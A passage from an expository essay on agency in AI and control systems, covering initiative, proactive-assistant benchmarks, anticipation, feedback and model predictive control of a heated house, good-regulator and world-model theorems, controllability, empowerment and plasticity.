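Whether a program acts without being prompted also seems to depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Many programs that "run themselves" rely on a scheduler, a separate program that launches others at set times. If we count the scheduler as part of a payroll program, the program starts itself; otherwise it responds to a call from its environment, even though it pays the same wages on the same day in both cases.

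Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an observer has to decide where a system ends, then a second observer has to decide where the first one ends, and so on without end. They conclude that a genuine agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building its own membrane. This answers the question for cells but doesn't help with software. Other philosophers end the chain of causes with acts of will that nothing causes. But most of their colleagues assume that acts of will are events in the brain, and every brain event has at least some cause.

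An event can help cause an act without calling for it. The overlap in the calendar helped cause the assistant's offer, but it called for the offer only if it would have led to one in almost any circumstances. Testing this starts with setting the boundary of the agent, usually between the system and the people it serves, since they want to know whether they asked for the act. If no instruction covers the act, the next step is to hold the suspected trigger constant and vary everything else. An alarm set for seven goes off whether its owner is asleep, already up or away on holiday, but a good assistant mentions an overlap between meetings only on some days, depending on which meetings matter and what the user is doing. The assistant can still be completely deterministic, because its whole state and all its inputs may fix what it does even though the overlap alone does not.

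The reply has two drawbacks. First, it makes initiative a matter of degree, because a rule with twenty conditions depends less on any single trigger than a rule with one. Second, whether a system acted unprompted still depends on where its boundary is drawn. If one AI agent notices a failing server and tells a second agent to restart it, the second agent is following an instruction, but from the point of view of the company that runs them, the pair acted unprompted. The same issue came up with memory in the case of the cart, and the remedy is again to state which system the claim is about.

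### Measuring when an assistant should step in

Most tests of AI agents cannot measure initiative because they begin by giving the agent a task. Ferreira describes two recent benchmarks that come closer. ProAgentBench uses recordings of real working sessions and separately scores decisions about when to assist and how. In its tests, long-term memory and a record of earlier activity improved predictions about when to assist. Initiative does not require memory, but memory seems to improve its timing. ProactBench tests whether an assistant acts on needs that the user has not stated.

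ProAgentBench uses precision, the share of an assistant's interventions that were appropriate, as a proxy for how much it disrupts people. An assistant can have low precision even if its false-alarm rate, the share of moments needing no help at which it steps in anyway, is also low. For example, an assistant might watch 1,000 moments in a day, at 20 of which the user would welcome help. If it steps in 30 times and is right 15 times, its false-alarm rate is 15 out of 980, or about 1.5%, but its precision is 15 out of 30, so half of its interruptions are unwanted. It also misses 5 of the 20 chances to help. An assistant that never spoke would have no false alarms but would miss all 20, so a test needs to count both kinds of error.

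Even precision treats all unwelcome interruptions as equally bad. Ferreira's threshold builds on work by Eric Horvitz, who treated stepping in as a decision under uncertainty, with the value of acting on one side and the cost of interrupting on the other. In the simplest version, welcome help is worth b, an unwelcome interruption costs c, and the assistant believes with probability p that the user would welcome help. Stepping in is worthwhile on average if

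p × b > (1 − p) × c, that is, if p > c / (b + c).

If b and c are equal, the assistant should speak whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the user is giving a talk and an interruption would do nine times as much harm as help would do good, it should be more than 90% sure. This is one way to set the threshold that Ferreira leaves open, although someone still has to estimate b, c and p. The right level of precision also depends on the user and the time of day.

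Ferreira's main criticism is that these benchmarks score timing as an isolated choice, without measuring whether the assistant had the authority to act or kept watching after it decided to wait. Good restraint is particularly hard to score because the evidence for it is the absence of an interruption.

### Initiative without environment-shaping, and the reverse

A system can show initiative even when it cannot shape its environment. In a contextual bandit, no action affects the next situation. An example is a service that sets the heating in one unrelated house after another. If it judges for itself whether each house needs attention, it may decide to warm a chilly one without being asked, but this has no effect on the next house.

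Agents shape their environment without initiative at least as often. When the owner orders insulation and the system installs it, the house loses heat more slowly for years, which affects every later decision about heating. But the system only did what the owner told it to do. Steels's rock-collecting robots shape their environment without any orders. They drop crumbs that change where other robots go next, but they drop every crumb by following a fixed rule for carrying samples back to the mothership.

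## Anticipation: acting on a prediction

A system anticipates if a prediction of a later state affects what it does now. Steels's robots never do this, but the forecast heater does it whenever it warms the house ahead of a cold night.

An early classification of behaviour with a separate category for prediction grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device called a predictor. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it was meant to extrapolate from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

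*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies the behaviour of animals and machines by comparing an object's inputs with its outputs, leaving aside how the object works inside. It makes four nested divisions, in which only active behaviour can be purposeful, only purposeful behaviour can have feedback, and only behaviour with feedback can be predictive.

- Passive or active: behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive. So is a soaring bird, which steers but takes its energy from the air.
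- Purposeless or purposeful: behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies. A clock does not, however orderly it is, because its movement has no final condition to reach.
- Without or with feedback: in behaviour with feedback, signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the strike, so the strike has none.
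- Non-predictive or predictive: an amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

Prediction also comes in different orders. The cat needs only first-order prediction, because it extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict at all, because smell gives it information about space but not about time.

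The paper classes prediction as a kind of feedback behavior, which leaves no place for a frog that aimed ahead of a moving fly. The frog would be predicting, but it strikes too fast for correction. Nothing can correct a stone in flight either, yet stone-throwing is the paper's own example of second-order prediction. Feedback and prediction are better treated as separate questions, because a controller can have either without the other. The paper allows for this, since it describes its divisions as arbitrary and says many others are possible.

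### Rosen's anticipatory systems

Rosen (2012) writes that an anticipatory system, strictly speaking, is one whose present change of state depends on future circumstances and not merely on the present or past. Scientists routinely refused to study such systems because they seemed to violate causality by putting an effect before its cause. *Anticipatory Systems*, the second edition of a book Rosen wrote in 1979, starts from this problem.

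Rosen's solution is to give the system a model. FoAM's *Anticipatory Systems* quotes his definition of an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself and its environment, and changes state now according to what the model predicts about a later time. The cause of the change is then the prediction, which exists in the present. The model does not have to be accurate, so a heater that warms the house for a predicted frost has still anticipated even if the frost never comes.

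Let o(t) be what a system observes at time t, M its model, and ŝ(t + h) the state that the model predicts for h hours later. The system's action is then

a(t) = π(o(t), ŝ(t + h)), where ŝ(t + h) = M(o(t)).

Substituting the second expression into the first gives

a(t) = π(o(t), M(o(t))).

Every term on the right-hand side is from time t or earlier, so this doesn't violate causality. But the action now depends only on the present observation, so an agent could behave the same way without predicting anything, by using a table worked out in advance, like the two-row table for insulating the house.

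This makes it hard to recognise anticipation from the outside. In a preface to Rosen's second edition, his daughter Judith Rosen argues that plants act on predictive models. Native plants in western New York start to go dormant in August, when changing day length and other cues signal the coming winter. Garden plants from warmer places bloom until the first freeze kills them. Growers can also fool Easter lilies into flowering in time for the market by imitating the conditions that precede their natural season. She takes these errors as proof that the plants rely on models.

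The lilies show that the plant depends on cues, but not that it predicts anything, because a fixed rule such as "stop growing when the days shorten" would make the same errors. Natural selection may have fitted the cue to the response, much as an engineer's calculation produced the two-row table. A better test is to change only the prediction and see whether the behavior changes. The forecast heater supplies a different amount of heat when its forecast is altered, while the two-row table contains no prediction to alter.

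### Three ways to keep a house at 20 degrees

Suppose it has been 10 degrees outside for a long time and the heated house is at 20. The house loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 degrees an hour, which the heating replaces. Then the temperature outside drops to 0 and stays there. The house now needs 4 degrees of heat an hour to remain at 20.

Feedback control corrects an error after measuring it. A proportional controller is a simple kind, which adds heat in proportion to the error:

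heat = 2 + (20 − T).

In the first cold hour the error is still zero, so the controller supplies 2, the house loses 4, and the room drops to 18. The controller then supplies 4 and the room rises to 18.4. After that it settles near 18.3 and never gets back to 20, because the controller supplies more than 2 only while there is an error. It stops where supply equals loss:

2 + (20 − T) = 0.2 × T, which gives T = 22 / 1.2 ≈ 18.3.

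A stronger response helps up to a point. If the controller multiplies the error by k, the final error is 2 / (k + 0.2), so k = 1.5 leaves the room 1.2 degrees too cold instead of 1.7. But if k is above 1.8, each correction overshoots by more than the last. With k = 2, the hourly readings are 18, 20.4, 17.5 and 21.0, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in patients with disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

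Engineers usually remove the lasting error with an integrator, a stored number that keeps changing until the error is zero. Suppose the controller replaces the fixed 2 with a number b, which starts at 2 and increases each hour by half the error. The room still falls to 18, but then it warms to 18.4, 19.3, 19.9 and 20.2 before settling at 20. By then b has risen to 4, the amount of heat the house needs.

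Feedforward control acts on a measured or predicted disturbance before it causes an error. Here the rule is

heat = 0.2 × (20 − outside temperature).

If the controller predicts that it will be 0 outside for the next hour, it supplies 4 units of heat, which keeps the room at 20 if the forecast is right. If it is still 10 outside, the same 4 units warm the room to 22 by the end of the hour. A controller that kept relying on this wrong forecast and never measured the room's temperature would eventually heat the room to 30. Feedforward also depends on knowing how fast the house loses heat. If the walls lose 0.25 of the temperature difference each hour, the room eventually cools to 16 even when the forecast is correct.

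Cows regulate their temperature through both feedback and anticipation. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a centre in the cow's brain that generates more heat when the blood cools, which is feedback. But if ice-cold air blows past the animal, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby regard feedback as the inferior method, kept in reserve, because it needs an error before it can act. Feedback is still useful as a reserve because predictions can be wrong.

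Model predictive control combines a forecast with repeated measurement. It is most useful when a controller has to act well ahead of time. Suppose that the heating can supply at most 3 degrees an hour, and that it will be 10 degrees outside for this hour, 0 for the next, and then 10 again. When the cold hour comes, even full heating will not keep up. The forecast heater proceeds as follows:

1. It measures the room, which is at 20, and reads the forecast.
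2. It lists possible plans for the next two hours and uses the house equation to calculate where each would lead.
3. It scores each plan by squaring the distance from 20 after each hour and adding the results. Lower scores are better.
4. It carries out the first hour of the best plan, then measures and plans again.

| Heat this hour, then next hour | Room after one hour | Room after two hours | Score |
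|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 3 | 20 | 19 | 1.00 |
| 2.5, then 3 | 20.5 | 19.4 | 0.61 |
| 3, then 3 | 21 | 19.8 | 1.04 |

The heater picks the middle plan, making the room slightly too warm now so that it will be less cold later. A controller that looked only one hour ahead would have chosen the first plan. Replanning limits the damage from a bad forecast. If the cold hour never arrives, the room is at 20.5, so the heater supplies 1.6 instead of 3 and the room returns to 20 an hour later.

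### Must a good controller contain a model?

The forecast heater contains an equation for the house, while the proportional controller has only a rule for correcting errors. Two results from the 1970s are correct but prove less than people often think. They seem to show that any controller that works well must have some kind of model.

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a system S, a regulator R that responds to it, and an outcome Z that the two jointly determine. In the house, S could be the outside temperature, R the heat supplied and Z the room temperature. Each state of the system occurs with a fixed probability. A regulator is best if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators follows a function

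h: S → R.

In other words, it always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

To prove this, suppose that when it is 0 outside, the heater sometimes supplies 4 and sometimes 3, so the room ends up at either 20 or 19. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common makes the outcome more predictable. A best regulator can't be improved this way, so all its responses to a given state must produce the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of those responses without doing any worse, which makes its response a function of the state, such as "10 outside, supply 2; 0 outside, supply 4".

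Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. Their title extends the claim to every good regulator, but in the text they concede that some equally good regulators are not models, and dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. An example is a heater that tosses a coin each hour to decide which of two identical boilers to use.

The word "model" is a bigger problem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the function could give the same response to every state. If the walls let no heat through, the best heater would do nothing whatever the weather, and this would count as a model of the weather. Even the more useful function above cannot predict tomorrow's temperature or what would happen if someone opened a window. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth writes that the theorem's original paper may have "the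 most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematical paper. The criterion of success is also odd, because holding the room at exactly 35 would also give an entropy of zero.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem that does apply to every good regulator, at least in deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. Some combined states of the agent and its environment count as good, and the agent is a good regulator if there is a group of these states that the two never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can then list the environment states that occur with it in the group, and treat the list as what the agent "believes". Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently as new observations arrive.

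Virgo and colleagues also admit that the model may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on the evidence. The theorem covers both cases, and in their view the model belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the system. The theorem therefore cannot show that a controller looks ahead.

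### The internal model principle

The other result has a better claim to its name. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version of it for systems with finitely many states. It rests on four assumptions:

- The outside world follows its own rule, and whatever state everything starts in, the controller and the thing it controls eventually fall into step with it.
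- From then on, the error is exactly zero.
- The controller uses error feedback, so nothing outside affects it while the error is zero.
- Differences in the outside world eventually make a difference to the controller.

The controller therefore contains a faithful copy of the rule that the outside world follows. While the error is zero, the controller receives no new information, but it must still supply whatever the changing conditions require, so something inside it has to change in step with them.

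The integrator in the heated house is the simplest case. Once the room is back at 20, the controller detects no error but continues to supply 4, because b keeps its value. This constant value is a complete model of a constant outside temperature. If the temperature outside rose and fell every day, the controller would need a part that oscillated with the same period. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives integrators and resonators as the standard examples in linear systems.

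*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines how realistic such assumptions are. The assumption about feedback fails when there is noise. If the goal is to stay between 19 and 21 degrees while gusts of wind cool the house, the controller has to keep responding even when the room is within that range. Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that each state of the outside world eventually corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, they can still show that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but not that it models the outside world alone.

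Even where the principle holds, the model need not be a forecast. The integrator, for example, did nothing about the cold until the room had fallen to 18. The principle also assumes that the controller cannot affect the outside world, so it has no bearing on whether a controller can predict the results of its own actions.

### What a general agent must know

Richens and colleagues set out to prove that some agents must have a world model, by which they mean an approximation of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues argue against the view, which they associate with Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation*, that an agent can use the world itself instead of a model.

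Their theorem has conditions on both the environment and the agent:

- The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the whole state, has at least two actions to choose from, and does not choose at random.
- Someone can give the agent any goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences.
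- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can watch what the agent does when given different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to have the agent bet on the results of its own actions. Imagine a robot and a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. We let the robot choose between two goals: step left and then get the door to open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or step right and get it to open more than 60 times. A competent robot steps right. If we raise the threshold from 60 to 80, it steps left. It switches at a threshold close to 70, so we can estimate how often the door opens from the robot's first steps, even if we can't inspect the robot's workings.

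For a probability of 0.7, goals of up to 100 steps and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of no more than about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. The proof needs only a small set of these either-or goals, so an agent can meet the proof's requirements without being good at everything.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

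They also prove that the result fails for myopic agents, meaning agents whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limits on what the probabilities could be. The theorem also doesn't apply to the insulating controller with a two-row table, because its policy is far-sighted but it has only one goal. One can infer little more from its choices than that insulating is worthwhile. An agent needs a world model in this sense when it can pursue many different goals over many steps.

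Some of the conditions are stricter than necessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is less than a half, and to environments the agent can only partly observe. Random choice makes the estimates less accurate, but the agent must still learn how its environment works. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough.

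Neither paper proves that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for any particular purpose. An agent that looked up its actions in a large enough table, covering every goal and history, would satisfy the theorem without consulting a prediction as it ran. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result in support of training a "language world model", which simulates the environments that language-based agents work in. The result supports this only indirectly, because it implies that a general enough agent would contain the information anyway. A separate model may still be easier to learn from, inspect or plan with, and Richens and colleagues see their theorem as a reason to build agents around explicit models.

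### Selection and control

To tell whether a system plans, we need to know what happens inside it. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) helps with this by separating two kinds of process, selection and control, which in his view the common notion of an optimiser combines. Demski was responding to a narrower definition of an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well. Demski thought this definition, which excludes thermostats, covered only selection.

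In selection, a process can try many options and compare them. A program that designs a bridge might generate and score a million designs, one after another. Bad designs along the way do no harm because only the final choice matters, and trying one design does not make the next any better or worse.

A control system takes a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile cannot fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn affects which routes are still open. This also makes a controller's success harder to measure. We can compare a bridge design with the other designs in the search, but to judge the missile we have to imagine what would have happened if it had flown differently.

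Demski compares five systems:

- A bottle cap does its job well but has no real sensors or means of acting.
- A thermostat senses an error and corrects it.
- A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, with no target written down anywhere inside it.
- A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but it probably steers by formula, without comparing alternatives.
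- A chess program considers a great many moves and evaluates each one before it plays.

The missile shows that prediction does not require search. The feedforward controller doesn't search either. It puts a forecast into a formula and gets 4. The forecast heater does search, like the chess program. It uses its model to compare three plans before heating the house, so it can reject a bad plan without trying it. Demski describes selection inside a controller as the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. The search can only be as good as the model it uses. A plan with a score of 0.61 may turn out badly if someone has left open a window that the model doesn't account for.

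Selection can also take place before a controller exists. Many kinds of plant evolved, and the ones that went dormant in time survived. An individual plant can therefore behave as though it had compared the options, without comparing anything.

Demski does not claim that the distinction between selection and control is sharp. For example, a gambler in a bandit problem can try the same slot machines repeatedly, and no choice affects how good the machines will be later. This resembles selection, but the gambler loses money on every bad pull, so Demski counts it as control. Demski also suggests that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. A chess program can be analysed as a controller if we ask whether it wins the game, and as a selection process if we ask how it finds its moves.

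### Predicting the world and changing it

A walker who hears that it will rain and takes an umbrella is anticipating. She has slightly changed the choices she will have later, but not the chance of rain or how wet the streets will be. People also often change their environment without anticipating the change. Those who cut across a lawn gradually wear a path that others then follow, though none of them were thinking about making one. A farmer who digs a drainage ditch in the dry season both anticipates the rain and changes what it will do to the field.

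The walker needs to predict only the chance of rain, P(s′), which is the same whatever she does. The farmer has to compare how the field would fare with and without a ditch, which requires P(s′ | s, a). Rosenblueth and colleagues' orders of prediction differ in a similar way. The cat has to predict only the mouse's path, while the stone-thrower also has to predict the result of the throw.

The forecast heater needs both kinds. It takes the weather as given but calculates what its own heating will do to the room. It also changes its later situation slightly by starting the cold hour with the room at 20.5 degrees instead of 20. With the same heating from then on, the extra half degree shrinks to 0.4 after an hour and to about 0.05 after ten. Insulation, by contrast, reduces heat loss on every cold night for as long as it lasts, whether or not anyone predicted the cold.

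## Capacity to influence: how much an agent could change

The forecast heater can predict a frost but cannot prevent one. Control engineers have an exact test for what a system can change, called controllability, which Rudolf Kalman formalised in 1960. *Controllability*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, calls a system controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any starting state to any desired final state in finite time.

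The test applies to linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the inputs:

x(next) = A x + B u

Here x lists the n variables that make up the state, and u is the input. A describes how the state develops by itself, and B shows which variables the input affects directly. Starting from x₀, two steps with inputs u₀ and u₁ lead to

A²x₀ + AB u₀ + B u₁.

The first input has passed through A once and the second has not, so together they can add any combination of B and AB to the state. After n steps the available directions are B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, and waiting longer adds no new ones. The textbook section *Classical controllability* gives the resulting test, the Kalman rank condition. A linear system is controllable if and only if the matrix

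M = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has full rank, which means that its columns point in n independent directions.

For the heated house, let the state consist of the room temperature T and the outside temperature W, and suppose for simplicity that the weather stays the same from hour to hour:

- T(next) = 0.8T + 0.2W + u
- W(next) = W

The heating acts only on the room, so B = (1, 0), and multiplying by A gives AB = (0.8, 0). Both columns have a zero in second place, so the matrix [B AB] has rank 1 instead of 2. The system is therefore not controllable, because the heater can change the room's temperature but not the weather.

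An input can also control a variable that it doesn't touch directly. Suppose that the heating warms the floor, F, which then warms the room, and ignore losses to the outside:

- T(next) = 0.8T + 0.2F
- F(next) = 0.1T + 0.9F + u

Now B = (0, 1) and AB = (0.2, 0.9). These vectors point in different directions, so two hours of suitable inputs can produce any pair of temperatures.

The test assumes that inputs can have any size and either sign, so "any pair" includes cold ones. *Classical controllability* gives a simple system that fails because its input is limited. The input is the rate at which the state changes and can only lie between 0 and 1, so the state can never go down. A real heater has a similar limit, since it cannot cool a room on a hot day. The test also takes A as fixed, so it leaves out the insulating system's main ability, changing the 0.2. The result is only a yes or no, so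 a fan heater and a power station can both pass.

What an agent can change also differs from what it can observe. Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. A part is observable if the outputs over time reveal its state. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed numerous inaccurate stability analyses on engineers who had overlooked the other parts.

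### Empowerment

Empowerment combines the two ideas in a single number. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought a measure of how good a situation is for any creature. They suggested that sugar is useful to a bacterium, social status to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each gives its owner more options. Similarly, strategy in the board game Othello improved when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

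Klyubin and colleagues measure how much an agent could change by treating its surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends an action into the channel and later receives an observation. The agent's empowerment is the most information that the observation could carry about the action. This is better than counting actions, because several actions may share a result and an action may have more than one possible result.

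Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between an action A and a later observation S is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

This depends on how often the agent takes each action, so empowerment is the largest value over all ways of choosing:

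empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel. Three small cases show how it works:

- A robot in a corridor can step left, step right or stay, and observes where it ends up. It has three distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.
- The same robot is in a sealed cell with no room to move. Every action leads to the same observation, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.
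- An agent has a two-way switch for a light, but the light goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. The best it can do is use both positions equally often, which makes H(S) equal to 1. The uncertainty that remains once the action is known is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81, so its empowerment is 0.19 bits.

A switch that is right three times out of four gives less than a fifth of the control of a perfect one, and one that is right half the time gives none. A switch that is always wrong gives the full 1 bit, because the agent can choose the opposite setting.

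If chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, map empowerment for a maze of 10 by 10 cells, treating each sequence of five moves as a single action. The values range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means an agent can reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best.

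Effects that an agent can't perceive don't add to its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Salge and colleagues' introduction shows the same thing with a box that an agent can push around a grid. If the agent perceives the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, because pushing it creates more outcomes that the agent can tell apart. If it doesn't, its empowerment is the same everywhere, although it can move the box just as far. A box that won't move lowers empowerment nearby whether or not the agent perceives it, because it blocks the way.

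Whoever measures empowerment therefore has to decide which observations to include and how far ahead to look. If the robot in the sealed cell could observe a record of its own attempted moves, its empowerment would no longer be zero. With a long enough horizon, an agent in the maze can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every position scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and empowerment no longer distinguishes a dead end from a junction. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings that can do everything have no reason to prefer one situation to another.

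Suppose the heated house is 20 degrees inside and 0 outside, the heating is either off or adds 4 degrees in an hour, and the system can read the room temperature. After an hour, the thermostat can make the room 16 or 20 degrees, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. The forecast heater has the same boiler and also has 1 bit. Its better policy makes no difference because empowerment depends on what the available actions could do, not on which ones the agent would choose.

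The insulating system has more options. If it can add insulation immediately, halving the 0.2, the room can be at 16, 18, 20 or 22 degrees after an hour, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. Once the walls are insulated, a room that starts at 20 degrees can reach only 18 or 22. Empowerment falls to 1 bit because the system can no longer choose whether to insulate. An agent that maximized only its empowerment over the next hour would therefore not insulate the walls.

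### Agents that rebuild a block world

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) gave simulated agents one task, to keep their own empowerment high, and observed what they built. The world is a three-dimensional grid, similar to Minecraft, in which each location is empty or contains a block of earth or the agent. The agent has twelve actions: it can move in four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of the six neighbouring locations, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It can carry one block at a time. Earth stays in place even in mid-air, but an agent with nothing under it falls.

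On each turn, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. It uses an exact model of the world to work out the state that each of its actions would lead to.
2. From each of these states, it tries out 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions in the model.
3. It counts the different locations in which it would end up, ignoring what has happened to the blocks.
4. It takes the action with the highest count, and chooses at random if there is a tie.

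There are 12¹⁵ sequences of this length, or about 15 quadrillion, so the agent has to rely on a sample. Sampling misses outcomes that few sequences reach. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and a random sequence leads to one of them 91% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time. Salge and colleagues' formula implies that 100 samples will find fewer than seven of the ten on average. The agent therefore tends to prefer positions from which many sequences lead to each outcome.

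In the first experiment, agents with three kinds of body used this same procedure. All of them started on flat ground in a world 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, with earth in the lowest five layers. After 1,000 turns, their worlds looked quite different:

- The climbing agent, which could step up by one block, usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, by which time it stood at the top of its staircase.
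- The flying agent had no use for earth. It cleared the blocks from the middle of the world and often left the corners standing.
- The non-climbing agent mostly stayed where it was and changed little, because it could never have climbed out of a hole.

Salge and colleagues also estimated how many locations an agent with a different body could reach if it took the builder's place. The climbing and flying agents each made a world that suited their own body better than the other's. In this small setting, an observer could work out how an agent moved from the blocks it left behind. The non-climbing agent could reach few locations in any of the worlds, and both other agents could reach more than it could even in the world it had maintained to suit itself.

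Swapping agents also helps to distinguish changing the environment from moving to a better place, although both are formally changes in the state. If an agent walks to a good junction in a maze and someone then replaces it with one placed elsewhere, the new agent gains nothing from that walk. But if the first agent builds a staircase, a new agent with a similar body can use it straight away.

The other experiments added lava, which kills an agent that comes next to it. The agents received no penalty for dying, but a dead agent cannot move, so every sequence of actions ends in the same location and its empowerment is zero. In one world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. Nearly all the agents immediately took a block from one step back, placed it over the stream as a bridge and crossed. The agent chose one action at a time, and each stage, from picking up the block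 to putting it down, increased the number of locations it could reach. It had no goal of getting to the other side, although its behavior looks like a plan to do so.

In the last experiment, lava spread across open ground every five turns. The agents found three ways to survive. Most often they placed a block at the level of the lava and stood on it, sometimes adding bridges to other blocks. Others dug a hole, covered it and excavated tunnels, which eventually gave them more room to move than the island did. A third group stopped the lava with dams and trenches. No agent died in about 50 trials. All the agents started from the same position, so the differences in strategy came from random sampling.

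These results depend on conditions that suit the method. The worlds were tiny and deterministic, and the agents had a perfect model of them. The experimenters also chose to count only the agent's final location, which is why the agents built structures for moving around. The experimenters suggest that agents that could also sense the blocks around them might build other things. They accept that an ordinary penalty for touching lava would have taught an agent to avoid it, though it would have given the agent no reason to dig tunnels or build staircases. The same rule produced all of these structures, even though none of them was written into it.

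### Plasticity

The environment also influences the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as an agent's capacity to be influenced by what it observes, and measures it in bits as well.

Mutual information will not do for this, because it is symmetric. If a button and a light always match, it doesn't show whether the button sets the light or the agent presses whichever button matches the light. Abel and colleagues build on directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For two sequences X and Y, it is

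I(X₁…Xₙ → Y₁…Yₙ) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every step i. Each term measures how much the Xs so far reveal about the present Y beyond what the earlier Ys had already revealed. Massey's version requires both sequences to start at the beginning and have the same length. Abel and colleagues extend it to any two stretches of time, so that one can ask, say, how much last week's observations influence today's actions. They then define:

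- plasticity = max over environments of I(observations → actions)
- empowerment = max over agents of I(actions → observations)

The maximum can run over many environments or agents, or over just one. With only one agent and one environment, there is nothing to maximise, so the two quantities measure the information that actually passes between them.

A system has some plasticity in an environment if and only if, at some step, its action is easier to predict from its observations and earlier actions together than from its earlier actions alone. A heater on a fixed timer has zero plasticity in every environment, because its actions depend only on how much time has passed.

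For one agent and one environment, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. An agent is a rule that maps the history so far to probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a rule that maps the history so far to probabilities for the next observation. The proof consists mostly of swapping the words "action" and "observation", which turns each definition into the other. The flow of information from observations to actions is therefore both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment.

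This is easiest to picture if the environment is another person. In Abel and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each one's bets are the other's observations. With more chips, Alice has more possible bets, which gives her more ways to influence Bob and gives Bob more to respond to. The result also implies that no agent, however capable, has any empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions.

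### How the two capacities conflict

The information that actions and observations share divides exactly into the part that flows one way and the part that flows the other:

I(actions; observations) = I(actions → observations) + I(observations → actions).

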